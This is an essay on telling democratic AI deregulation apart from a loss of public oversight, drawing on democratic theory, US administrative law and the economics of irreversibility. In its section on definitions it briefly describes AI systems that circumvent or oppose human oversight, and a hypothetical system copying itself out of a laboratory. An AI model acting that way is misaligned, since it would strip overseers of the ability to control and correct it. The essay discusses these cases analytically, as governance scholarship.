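# When Less AI Regulation Is a Democratic Choice and When It Is a Loss of Oversight

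## What counts as deregulation, oversight and loss of control

Elected governments can make and relax binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Relaxing them is ordinary democratic politics, because parties campaign on it, voters reward or punish it, and the next government may disagree. But a government can also lawfully reach a point where the state no longer knows what AI developers are doing, or knows but cannot make them change it. Scholars have no agreed way to tell the two apart, partly because they use some words, especially "regulation" and "control", in several senses.

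### Regulation and deregulation

Koop and Lodge (2015), in *What is regulation?*, checked whether social scientists mean the same thing by "regulation". In the twenty most-cited articles on the subject from each of six disciplines, explicit definitions were very rare, but usage was more uniform than the lack of definitions suggests. In the typical case, a public body deliberately sets binding standards for the economic activity of private firms, monitors whether the firms meet them, and penalises those that do not.

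Koop and Lodge note that many authors rely on the sociologist Philip Selznick's older definition of regulation as sustained and focused control by a public agency over "activities that are valued by the community". Because the regulated activity is valued, a regulator of AI is not trying to abolish it, just as a licence presupposes that people want the licensed thing. The legal scholar Julia Black defines regulation more widely, as any sustained attempt to alter other people's behaviour by defined standards, whoever makes the attempt, so an AI company that polices its suppliers is regulating. Selznick's narrower definition is more useful here because the question concerns what governments give up. Under it, a company's voluntary safety pledge is not regulation, so dropping the pledge is not deregulation.

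Deregulation means removing, weakening, delaying or declining to enforce binding rules. A parliament can repeal a testing requirement. A ministry can raise its threshold so that it covers fewer models, or postpone the date it takes effect. An agency can also weaken the requirement in practice by opening no cases, without any change to the text of the law. In *Structural Deregulation*, a Harvard Law Review article on US federal agencies, Freeman and Jacobs call such changes "substantive" and distinguish them from structural deregulation, which weakens the agency itself. They argue that substantive changes usually have to go through open procedures and face review in court, so a new administration can reverse them fairly easily.

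### Oversight

Oversight is the ability of public bodies to find out what AI developers and systems are doing, judge it, and make them change it. It requires all three. An agency that receives no incident reports cannot find out what is happening, and an agency that has reports but no engineers to read them cannot judge it. If its engineers conclude that a model is dangerous but it has no power to suspend the model, it cannot force a change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in cybernetic terms, as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that can fail if any part breaks down.

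*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) summarises a distinction political scientists make between two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, officials look for problems themselves, for instance by testing every model before release. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait for outsiders such as employees, journalists or injured users to report a problem. Fire alarm oversight needs fewer staff, but it works only if somebody outside the company can see the problem and somebody in government can act on the report.

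Regulation and oversight overlap without being the same thing. A country can have a strict rule and nobody to check compliance with it. It can also have no rule specific to AI and a capable agency that examines models under general powers or by agreement with the developers. (AI engineers use "human oversight" for a person who supervises one particular system. That is a different matter, and "oversight" here always refers to public bodies.)

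### Two meanings of "loss of control"

In AI safety research, "loss of control" normally means losing control of an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, defines the term for a single operator, whose system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can neither prevent unwanted outcomes nor return the system to an earlier safe state (quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, 2026).

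Even within this technical sense, the definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, collected them for Apollo Research, a research organisation, and found disagreement over how capable the system must be and whether recovery must be impossible. They propose sorting cases by severity and persistence, from a "deviation" that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction.

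In the political sense, a society has lost control of AI when the public and its institutions can no longer change course on it. Chin and colleagues come closest to a definition that fits this sense. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals when circumstances change. One of their examples is a government that still exists but cannot set goals in the form of laws because it cannot convene to pass legislation. They also insist that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

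Their framework needs narrowing before it can be used to classify government actions. It counts some control as lost whenever any part of the loop fails, and their cases include even a bus company that misjudges its routes because it counts only the passengers who use its app. By that standard, nearly every government has lost some control of nearly everything. But their point that anyone claiming a loss of control has to say who lost it, and at what level, applies here unchanged. A province, for example, may be unable to change course on AI while the nation it belongs to still can.

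Either kind of loss can happen without the other. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, and a well-staffed agency orders the data centres hosting it to shut down, which they do. The developer lost control of the system for a time, but the society did not lose control of AI. Suppose instead that every AI system in a country does exactly what its developer intends, but the state can neither discover those intentions nor change them. The society has then lost control of AI, even though no system has escaped.

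The two senses are close in what researchers call passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes this category from an earlier edition of the international report. In the passive case, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the results. In the active case, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise counts both as loss of control. Chin and colleagues describe a passive case involving all of humanity, in which individually sensible delegations slowly accumulate. Other researchers call this gradual disempowerment. But delegating a decision becomes a loss of control in the political sense only when people cannot take it back.

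A society can become unable to change how it uses a technology even if its machines obey and no law forbids the change. The standard account of how this happens is a dilemma set out by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Early in the life of a technology, people know too little about its effects to say which controls they need. Later they know enough, but by then, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it and obstruct effective control. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI makes the problem worse, because companies and public bodies keep deploying it in critical infrastructure, where the harm may come before anyone recognises the fault. It adds that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

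### Why legality gives no warning

Lawful erosion is a loss of oversight through legal steps taken by legitimate authorities, such as cutting a budget, postponing a deadline or leaving a vacancy open. Governments do all of these things every year for good reasons. Much of the machinery that protects a constitution starts with a violation that judges, auditors and opposition parties can point to, such as a coup, a rigged vote or a minister ignoring a court order, but lawful erosion involves no violation at any stage.

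A loss of AI oversight, like the erosion of democracy, can be difficult to detect. Peterson notes that democracy now often erodes through formally lawful channels. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, observes that defenders of democracy are ready for violent takeovers and visible transgressions but have more difficulty with threats inside seemingly legal mechanisms, and often cannot agree whether there is a threat. Both sources concern democracy as a whole, though, and a country could lose its oversight of AI while its elections stayed entirely fair.

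Looking for bad intentions does not solve this problem. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that carries out a reform that may open the way to later breaches of the rule of law. Citizens have to decide whether to replace that government without being sure what it wants. Harmless and harmful governments can enact the same text. With AI oversight, intentions also may not matter much. A finance ministry that cuts a testing agency purely to save money leaves the country with as few testers as a ministry that makes the same cut because it wants the agency gone.

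### Two ways to be wrong

Any test for telling policy from loss of control can mistake an ordinary policy change for a loss of control, or fail to recognize a real one. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that loose vocabulary about technology leads people to overlook changes that ought to worry them or overreact to minor ones. Stix and colleagues similarly argue that the lack of a workable definition of "loss of control" in its technical sense encourages "crying wolf" and also hides early warnings.

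Mistaking a democratic choice for a loss of oversight harms the voters who wanted lighter rules, because their opponents now treat a fair win as an assault on the state. It also harms developers and their customers if the false alarm keeps alive a rule that a majority had decided to drop. Whoever raised the alarm loses credibility, and fewer people will listen next time. Failing to notice a real loss of oversight harms people whom an AI system injures because nobody was left to check it. It also harms a later majority that wants to change course and finds that it cannot, because its government may first have to spend years rebuilding what an earlier one took apart.

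A false alarm immediately harms people who can complain about it, while a missed loss of oversight does its harm later, partly to people who had no vote in the matter. The volume of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how often each error happens. These differences do not show which error is worse.

Even a decent test for loss of control is not enough to settle arguments, because most of its alarms could be false. As a hypothetical example, if governments make 200 lawful changes to AI oversight, ten of them might be real losses of control. A test that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the other 190 raises 28 alarms, 19 of them false. Requiring stronger evidence before each alarm would reduce the false alarms, but the test would probably miss more than one of the ten real losses.

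### Three invented governments

Imagine a country with one rule on AI and one agency. The rule requires a developer to obtain a licence before it releases a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The agency employs 100 people, who test the models. Three different governments might then come to power:

- Government A repeals the rule and keeps the agency.
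- Government B keeps the rule and cuts the agency to five people.
- Government C repeals the rule and bars any successor from restoring it for ten years. It keeps the agency, so it differs from A only in the bar.

Each of them won a fair election, and each acts within the constitution, which in this country permits even C's bar.

| | Licensing rule | Agency staff | When a successor could restore the rule |
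|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | In force | 100 | Does not arise |
| Government A | Gone | 100 | As soon as it has a majority |
| Government B | In force | 5 | Does not arise |
| Government C | Gone | 100 | After ten years |

The obvious way to measure deregulation is to count rules. Trackers of deregulation do something like this. Freeman and Jacobs cite one from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, that collected delayed, repealed and new rules. In the invented country, the count falls from one to zero under A and stays at one under B, so A ranks as worse than B. A and C rank equally.

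If testing one model takes ten people two months, an agency with a hundred people can test 60 models a year, and one with five people can test three. If developers release 30 models a year, B's agency must either license 27 of them untested or leave them in a queue that never clears. The licensing rule is still in force, and the number of rules has not changed.

Counting staff instead reverses the order, with B worst and A and C level again. But a staff count would not show whether A's hundred testers can still demand a model from its developer. If that power came from the rule A repealed, the testers are of little use. Neither count separates A from C, although C has made its decision harder for later majorities to change than it was to make. This is called entrenchment, and Freeman and Jacobs point out that democratic norms disfavour it. Counting the years until the rule could return would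 identify C but miss B.

Which of the three governments, if any, has presided over a loss of control therefore depends on what one thinks a democracy has to keep. There are six main views:

1. A reduction in oversight is a democratic choice if an elected government made it by lawful procedure, whatever the reduction contains.
2. It is a democratic choice only if a later majority can change the decision and undo its consequences in time to matter.
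3. A state may drop rules on AI as long as it keeps the knowledge, staff, access, authority and money to notice trouble and respond to it.
4. The public or its legislature must have known what it was giving up and must have had a real chance to refuse.
5. There is some oversight that no majority may give up, however lawful the procedure and however well informed the voters.
6. No neutral line exists, because every test starts from a political judgement about how much oversight there ought to have been in the first place.

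## The view that a lawful decision by an elected government is enough

The simplest way to judge a cut in oversight is to ask only how the government made it. Political philosophers call this kind of view proceduralism. Proceduralists, who need not believe that majorities are wise, start from the fact that people disagree and ask who should decide when everyone must live under the same rule.

### Equal votes and the right to be wrong

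In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) imagines a citizen who disagrees with a legislature's decision on a question of rights. She asks why some five hundred legislators get to decide a matter that affects her and a quarter of a billion others. They can answer that she had the same say as everyone else in choosing them. She then asks why the legislators who agreed with her did not get more weight. The answer is majority rule, which favours neither outcome in advance and gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions are to count equally.

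Waldron cites a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May considered votes between two options and set four conditions for a fair rule:

- It always yields a result, even if the result is a tie.
- It ignores who cast which vote.
- It ignores which option is which, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- If the options are tied and one voter moves towards an option, that option wins.

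Simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets all four of May's conditions. The condition that matters most for deregulation is neutrality, which requires a voting rule to treat the options alike. Suppose a legislature of 100 could enact a licensing requirement for AI models by simple majority but needed 60 votes to repeal it. Forty-one members who wanted to keep the requirement would defeat 59 who wanted to repeal it. The procedure would favour having the requirement, whatever the arguments for it. A proceduralist therefore holds that no level of regulation has special status and that repeal needs no stronger justification than enactment. Waldron's examples of responsible lawmaking fit this view. In the 1960s the British Parliament liberalised abortion law, legalised homosexual acts between consenting adults and abolished the death penalty for murder, each time undoing older law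 by ordinary vote.

Waldron accepts one limit on majority voting, which he credits to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which of them goes overboard, though they may vote on a general rule for choosing. A law on AI licensing is a general rule, so this limit does not apply to it.

Waldron was writing about rights, and AI policy is largely about risk. But if a majority may settle what rights people have, it seems odd to deny that it may settle how much risk they will run. Risk is partly a matter of fact, and some people know the facts better than others, but Walzer (1981) argues in *Philosophy and Democracy* that knowing the right decision does not give someone the right to make it. He imagines two buttons on his desk, each of which would put a policy into effect. Though he is convinced that policy A is right, as a citizen of a democracy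 he should wait for the people's decision and accept policy B if they choose it, because the people "have a right to act wrongly". Similarly, an AI researcher who is certain that licensing prevents disasters may campaign for it, but being right would not entitle her to keep it in force.

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, explains why the losers have a duty to comply. People who have conflicting interests and disagree even about justice need a way of treating one another as equals that each of them can see. He calls this public equality, and an equal say in making the law is one way to achieve it. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, sets out to justify the view that someone who disobeys such a law fails to respect the equality of her fellow citizens. *Judgments of Superiority* (2016), a book excerpt by Jason Brennan published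 on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes Christiano describing disregard for a democratic law as "treating myself like a god or the others like children". Brennan, a critic of democracy, does not accept the argument.

Other philosophers reject the right to decide wrongly. In *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Barry (2011) argues against the claim that when a democratic society adopts certain wrongful policies by democratic procedures, others have a duty not to actively prevent it. Even if Barry is wrong and this duty exists, it only forbids blocking the decision. People may still describe what the decision did, and Walzer agrees that the losers may go on criticising. Proceduralism therefore gives a good reason not to override the voters, but it does not show that the country has kept control, because a majority can rightfully pass a repeal that leaves the state unable to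 change course on AI.

### How American deregulators justify themselves

The Trump administration has published its reasons for loosening AI rules. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with the president's statement that the United States must maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The first heading of its first part is "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". In a passage quoted by the trade news outlet Construction Dive, the White House called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. The phrase "at this early stage" reflects only one side of Collingridge's dilemma and leaves out the disadvantages of waiting.

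Trump gave similar reasons in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed federal officials to challenge state AI laws. He wrote that AI leadership promotes national and economic security, and that he had already revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". According to HSToday's *White House issues executive order to establish national framework for artificial intelligence*, the accompanying fact sheet added more ordinary economic concerns about the cost of complying with varying state laws, barriers to entry for developers, and competitiveness.

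*Rights and Majorities* (Waldron 1990) distinguishes whether a decision is justified, meaning right on its merits, from whether it is politically legitimate. The White House's reasons are about results, so they concern justification, and people can dispute them with evidence. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast 2026) points out that this figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A voter who finds all these reasons poor could still accept that the president had the authority to act.

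The order bases its legitimacy on the authority that the Constitution and the laws give the president, as presidents of both parties routinely do when opening such documents. The plan also had some procedural legitimacy. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports that Trump told agencies to write it after extensive public comment from academia, civil society and industry. The plan also needed less procedural support than a law would, because publishing it repealed nothing. *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, describes its goals as nonbinding.

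### What lawful procedure requires

A majority can act unlawfully. Crooked Timber's *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013) describes a case from ancient Athens in which naval commanders won a battle but failed to rescue stranded sailors because of a storm. The law required a jury trial. Instead, a critical mass of the assembly shouted that it was shocking not to let the people do whatever they wished, and ordered the commanders executed together. A proceduralist can condemn this whether or not the commanders deserved to die, because the assembly broke the rules that made its decisions binding.

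Modern procedure also depends on who is acting. Waldron confines his argument to laws that an elected legislature passes. Presidents and ministers may have won elections too, but he notes that almost everyone accepts that courts may require officials to stay within their legal authority. Officials carry out much deregulation. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and in 1983 the Supreme Court explained how that standard applies when an agency wants to drop a rule.

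The case was *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to fit new cars with passive restraints, which protect passengers automatically. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, and the department expected airbags in about 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent, and passengers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The department's road safety agency, by then under the Reagan administration, rescinded the requirement before it took effect. It said it was no longer confident of significant safety benefits, and that compliance would cost about a billion dollars.

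All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. A passenger has to detach an automatic belt to avoid wearing it, so many people who are too lazy to buckle an ordinary belt would leave an automatic one on.

The Court held that an agency must give reasons when it rescinds a rule, as it must when it enacts one. It rejected the carmakers' argument that rescinding a rule resembles never having made one, a choice that courts hardly review. Any presumption, the Court added, would be against changes in current policy that the record did not justify, not against regulation. Four justices, in a partial dissent by William Rehnquist, stressed that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and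 benefits of its rules. The requirement to give reasons led the department to issue a new passive-restraint rule in 1984.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned a change toward stricter regulation. The Federal Communications Commission had tolerated isolated swear words on broadcast television, then decided that even one could be indecent. A lower court faulted the commission for not explaining why its old reasons no longer held. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and must have good reasons for the new one, but need not prove them better than the old reasons. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old one.

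An agency might require safety tests before an AI model is released and later want to drop the requirement. If it argues that developers have learned to pass the tests without making their models safer, *State Farm* requires it to consider harder tests. If it claims that the models are less dangerous than it found three years earlier, *Fox* requires it to address the earlier finding. But if it says that the new government gives more weight to speed, and the statute allows that, the courts should let the repeal stand.

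The duty has large gaps. Congress can repeal a statute without explaining why to a court, and the duty mostly does not cover decisions about an agency's staffing. It also does not bind the president, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Act. Trump could therefore revoke Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI as easily as Biden had issued it. A proceduralist will find nothing wrong with that, since an order issued on one president's signature has no claim to survive revocation by the next.

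### When every step is lawful

Scholars of democratic decline think that judging decisions one at a time misses how democracies now fail. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, without a coup. Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes rulers who use ordinary legal tools, such as libel suits and election laws, against their opponents. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) studies leaders who use an electoral mandate to change the law until little limits their power, with Viktor Orbán's Hungary as a leading case. Each step may be legal and may resemble a law in some healthy democracy, but together the steps remove the checks on the leader's power.

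AI oversight could disappear in the same way. Suppose a legislature ends government testing of models before release because companies must report serious incidents anyway. Two years later it ends incident reporting to reduce paperwork, reasoning that employees can always alert the authorities. Later it lets the legal protection for those employees expire because they have reported almost nothing. Each of the first two decisions made sense only because of a safeguard that the next one removed. A court that examined each law separately would find nothing wrong, and the legislators who voted for each may have been sincere.

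Peterson adds a reason to expect that governments will get better at this. He models public agencies that use AI to make administrative decisions. To make those decisions reviewable, an agency has to turn broad laws into stable criteria for which actions pass and which are flagged. The criteria deter blatant violations, but a later government can study them, and officials can revise a submission until it passes. In his model, once blatant violations are rare, making review both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the danger. His subject is AI inside government, but a duty to give reasons has the same weakness, because agency lawyers have known since *State Farm* what a sufficient explanation has to contain.

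Proceduralists object to adding the steps together. Waldron thinks people should not use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" merely because they disagree with an outcome. He distinguishes the people who lost the vote from the people whose rights the decision concerns. To show tyranny, someone who lost the vote must show that the decision was wrong and that it damaged the rights of a group she belongs to. Without a similar test, people could call any run of policy defeats a "loss of control". The opposition could pick a starting date, list every repeal since then and declare the total illegitimate, although it could not have won an argument about any single repeal.

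Someone also has to decide whether a lawful decision is enough. If judges do, they too settle their disagreements by majority vote, and five justices outvote four. Waldron's citizen can then ask why those nine should decide, and nobody can answer that she had an equal say in choosing them.

This reply is a good one, but American deregulators are badly placed to use it, because their own case against state AI laws rests on the laws' combined effect. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the trade group's count, as reported by Broadband Breakfast. Elected legislatures passed those laws by lawful procedure, and much of the complaint is that together they burden developers. Congress may well have the authority to override them. But deregulators who argue that lawful regulations add up to paralysis cannot object in principle when others consider the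 combined effect of lawful repeals.

Applying the proceduralists' own conditions also requires judging the whole system. Waldron's argument assumes a society with democratic institutions and courts in reasonably good order, a general commitment to rights, and disagreement in good faith. If any of these conditions fails, he says, the argument may not hold. One cannot tell from a single statute whether a country still meets them. Waldron requires only reasonable fairness, yet he calls the state of American redistricting, the drawing of electoral boundaries, "disgraceful". Christiano likewise holds that a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights. His example is a legislature that bars just one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two.

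The Knight Institute essay argues that AI systems can shape the preferences citizens express at the polls, which might make it incoherent to speak of what a democracy wants, or at least leave those preferences open to subversion. When the essay appeared, roughly four in ten American adults got news through Facebook's newsfeed algorithm. In its strongest form, though, this argument would discredit a vote for strict rules as much as a vote for lax ones. It counts against deregulation in particular only if there is evidence that the companies that stood to gain influenced the result.

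The erosion argument therefore works best where the lawful steps damage elections, courts, or citizens' freedom to organise and speak, because proceduralists then have their own reasons to judge the steps by their combined effect. It is weaker against a country that has stopped overseeing AI while its elections remain fair. To condemn that country, a critic has to argue that AI oversight deserves special protection. Fallon (2008) offers a possible model in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, where he replies to Waldron by proposing that legislatures and courts should each be able to veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. He deliberately gives up neutrality to protect these rights because he thinks they are especially valuable. A critic could similarly propose making AI oversight harder to repeal, but would first have to show that oversight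 is comparable to a fundamental right.

Of the three invented governments, A is the easy case for a proceduralist, because its successors are free to bring back the licensing rule. C is harder. The constitution permits its ten-year bar, so a proceduralist who looks only at legality must accept it. But Walzer allows the people to act wrongly only if they do not prevent future democratic action on the same matter. The bar prevents such action for ten years, so a proceduralist who follows Walzer must reject it.

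B poses a different problem for this view, because its country has made two lawful decisions that conflict. One requires a licence for every frontier model, and the other funds only five testers, far too few for the work. No majority voted to release the models they cannot test, or to hold those models back indefinitely. Majority rule gives no way to tell which decision is the people's choice. A proceduralist can reply that the next parliament is free to restore the budget, but that would not bring back the 95 people who left.

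## The view that the decision must be reversible

People who think a democratic decision must be reversible call a cut in oversight a democratic choice only if a later majority could still put things right in time. Like the proceduralists, they start from majority rule, but they ask why the losers of a vote should accept the result. In Government B's case, they give more weight to the years its agency may need to replace its lost testers than to the vote that cut the agency's budget.

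### Why losers accept the result

In *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, Bangert (2020) adopts a common argument from the philosopher John Rawls that people who lose a vote accept the law because they may later form a majority and make the law themselves. The legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius used a similar idea to defend majority rule (in Zippelius, Lohmar and Strübel 1987). He trusted in a long process of trial and error, in which anyone may criticise a decision and a later majority may revise it. He did not think that a narrow majority is wiser than the minority it defeats. If it were, he pointed out, an unreasonable minority would have to become reasonable as soon as it won an election.

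Zippelius lists Alexis de Tocqueville among those who doubted the wisdom of majorities, but Tocqueville also saw the value of being able to correct their mistakes. In *Democracy in America* (1835), he wrote that the great privilege of the Americans was not only to be more enlightened than other nations but also to be able to make mistakes they could repair. He warned, however, that a democracy learns the truth only from experience, and that many nations could perish while waiting for the results of their errors.

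The case for reversibility is that voters can't always correct a mistake at the next election. Suppose a minority opposes repealing an AI licensing rule because it expects a disaster. The chance of winning the next election is no comfort to its members if the disaster would come first, or if winning would not allow them to repair the damage.

This argument is weak because it assumes that losers comply in the hope of winning later. Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, surveyed the research and concluded that scholars have paid too little attention to why losers comply. Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, makes majority rule depend on whether outvoted minorities accept decisions instead of leaving the voting unit, but people might stay for many other reasons. They may fear disorder, or they may respect their neighbours' equal say, as Christiano thinks they should. Some minorities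 will never win, yet few people conclude that their members may ignore the tax laws. The chance of a later victory is therefore only one of several reasons to obey, and a law keeps some authority even if its effects turn out to be permanent.

### The West German dispute over nuclear power

West Germans argued about this in the 1980s, when protest movements opposed elected governments' support for nuclear power stations and the stationing of American nuclear missiles. *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"), edited by Guggenberger and Offe (1984), collects essays on majority rule from this period, including Norberto Bobbio's *Die Mehrheitsregel* (1984) on the rule's limits and paradoxes.

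Nuclear power became the standard example of an irreversible decision because of its waste. In *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, a German book on reversibility in democratic theory, Andrae (2017) writes that people must store the waste for ten thousand years. He quotes the sociologist Claus Offe as saying that the waste will determine the living conditions of future generations for millennia, like a fact of nature. Even if those generations vote unanimously against nuclear power, they will still have to guard the waste.

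Voters had not clearly chosen nuclear power either. The historian Frank Uekötter, writing in *Ökologie und Demokratie* by Varwick, Celikates and colleagues (2022), describes how the electricity company RWE ordered the reactor Biblis A in 1969, which is usually seen as the breakthrough of nuclear power in West Germany. RWE did so without the broad public debate that, in Uekötter's view, should come before a step with such consequences. Repealing AI rules could work in the same way. Legislators who drop a licensing rule may be able to restore it, but developers may by then have done something irreversible.

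Some critics of majority rule argued that citizens accept it only for ordinary questions, so a majority cannot bind a minority that believes its survival, safety or living conditions are at stake. Zippelius replied that existential questions need a binding decision even more than ordinary ones do, because people are more likely to fight a civil war over them. He added that whoever decided in place of the majority would have to claim better insight, and their opponents could claim the same. Bangert recalls that the philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether a benevolent, well-informed tyranny might deal with long-term threats better than a democracy. Bangert rejects the idea because the tyrant would know no more about the future than anyone else and could make far worse mistakes.

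Zippelius has the better argument about obedience. If every minority could exempt itself from laws it considered irreversible, the country would have no settled law on the matters that most need it. But he also describes politics as trial and error, which assumes that people will be around to correct the errors. He even says that a majority may not take away anyone's continuing right to take part in decisions as an equal. The remaining dispute is whether an equal vote in ten years is enough, or whether voters must also have something left to choose by then. Andrae thinks they must. He argues that the membership of "the people" changes over time, and that today's voters can reduce the options of successors who had no say.

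Later events partly supported Zippelius's confidence. According to Uekötter, German power companies ordered no new reactors after 1982, and a broad consensus to abandon nuclear power formed after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The last German reactors closed in 2023. The protesters of the 1970s, or their children, had got the policy they wanted, although the nuclear waste remains. But Uekötter also credits the industry's own troubles, as plants cost more and broke down more often than expected and forecasts of electricity demand kept shrinking. A later majority might have found a cheap and profitable industry much harder to close.

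### Changing the law and undoing its effects

Andrae distinguishes revisability from reversibility. A decision is revisable if a later majority can change the law, and reversible if people can undo its consequences. He cites the political scientist Adam Przeworski's statement that "The essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively", and argues that it is meaningful only if decisions are both revisable and reversible.

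A decision can meet either condition without the other. If Government A's successors bring the licensing rule back after two years, developers will by then have released 60 models without a licence. Some developers may have published their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone who downloaded them can keep a copy even after the rule returns. Government C's successors, by contrast, cannot change the law for ten years, but they might undo much of its effect by other means, such as paying developers to submit their models for testing.

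Irreversibility also comes in two degrees. Andrae calls a consequence strictly irreversible if some options are gone even in theory, as with nuclear waste. In the more common case, which he calls factual irreversibility, people could undo the consequence but the expense or difficulty deters them. Andrae mentions currency reforms and the change from planned to market economies, which affect so many parts of society that they are hard to reverse. He also mentions lock-in, in which a long run of past choices gives one option an advantage over alternatives that may have been better at the start. If hospitals and banks build their work around unlicensed AI models, each year of use makes a new licensing rule more expensive to apply, which is the later half of Collingridge's dilemma.

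Two of Andrae's clarifications keep the idea of practical irreversibility from applying to everything. First, a cost is prohibitive only if it deters a society from an alternative it would prefer. Berlin spent more than 100 million euros taking down the Palace of the Republic, the old East German parliament building, so that cost was high but not prohibitive. Second, restoration doesn't require bringing back the identical thing, as long as the replacement is about as useful. A new testing agency with a different name and staff would count as a restoration of the old one if it could do the same work.

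Politicians do not always regard irreversibility as a drawback. Andrae notes that some want to leave a lasting legacy. He also cites the economists Persson and Svensson (1989), who study how a government can restrict the choices of a successor with different preferences and use Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain as one example. A government that expects to lose the next election may see little value in leaving its opponents a way to restore the old rules, and might even benefit from removing it.

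### What keeping an option open is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when nobody yet knows how valuable the area will prove. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They showed that someone who replaces the unknown future benefits with their average will choose irreversible development too often, because the calculation leaves out what people may learn by waiting. Economists call the missing amount quasi-option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one expects to know more before making it.

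An invented two-period example shows how this applies to AI rules. Repealing a licensing rule brings a gain of 10 in each period. With the rule repealed, a danger has a probability of 0.1 of appearing in the second period. It causes a loss of 200 if the rule cannot return and 20 if it can. Keeping the rule in force prevents the danger.

| | No danger (probability 0.9) | Danger (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
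|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule in both periods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeal irreversibly | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 200 = −190 | −1 |
| Repeal reversibly | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 17 |
| Keep the rule for one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The expected total is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 190 = −1 for irreversible repeal and 18 − 1 = 17 for reversible repeal. Both totals assume that the second gain of 10 disappears if the danger appears. This makes sense for reversible repeal, because the rule is back in force, but it is less obvious for irreversible repeal. If the gain continued alongside the danger, irreversible repeal would score exactly 0, the same as keeping the rule. The conclusion that irreversible repeal is worse than keeping the rule therefore depends on this assumption, but reversible repeal stays far ahead with or without it.

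The last row of the table contains the quasi-option value. A government that must decide now for both periods gets 0 from keeping the rule. If it can keep the rule for one period, see whether the danger appears and then decide, it gets 9. That difference can change the right decision. If the probability of danger is 7 per cent, waiting one period scores 9.3, compared with 5.3 for irreversible repeal and 0 for keeping the rule for ever. In this example, a government that ignores what it might learn will repeal irreversibly whenever the probability is below about 9.5 per cent, although it should do so only below 5 per cent.

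Reversible repeal is also better than waiting, because it yields the first period's gain. Anyone who accepts the numbers should therefore favour repeal, as long as the rule can be restored. The economics of irreversibility supports making rules easy to restore, for example by suspending a rule for a fixed time instead of repealing it, but it gives no general support to keeping rules.

The example makes further assumptions that real governments cannot rely on. It treats the probability as known, although AI experts' estimates differ by large factors. It measures every gain and loss on one scale and values a gain now the same as a gain later. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 as no worse than a certain loss of 20, although many people would accept a larger certain loss to avoid a catastrophe. Finally, it adds up gains and losses across a whole society, although developers may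 receive most of the gains while other people may bear the risk.

### Caution can be irreversible too

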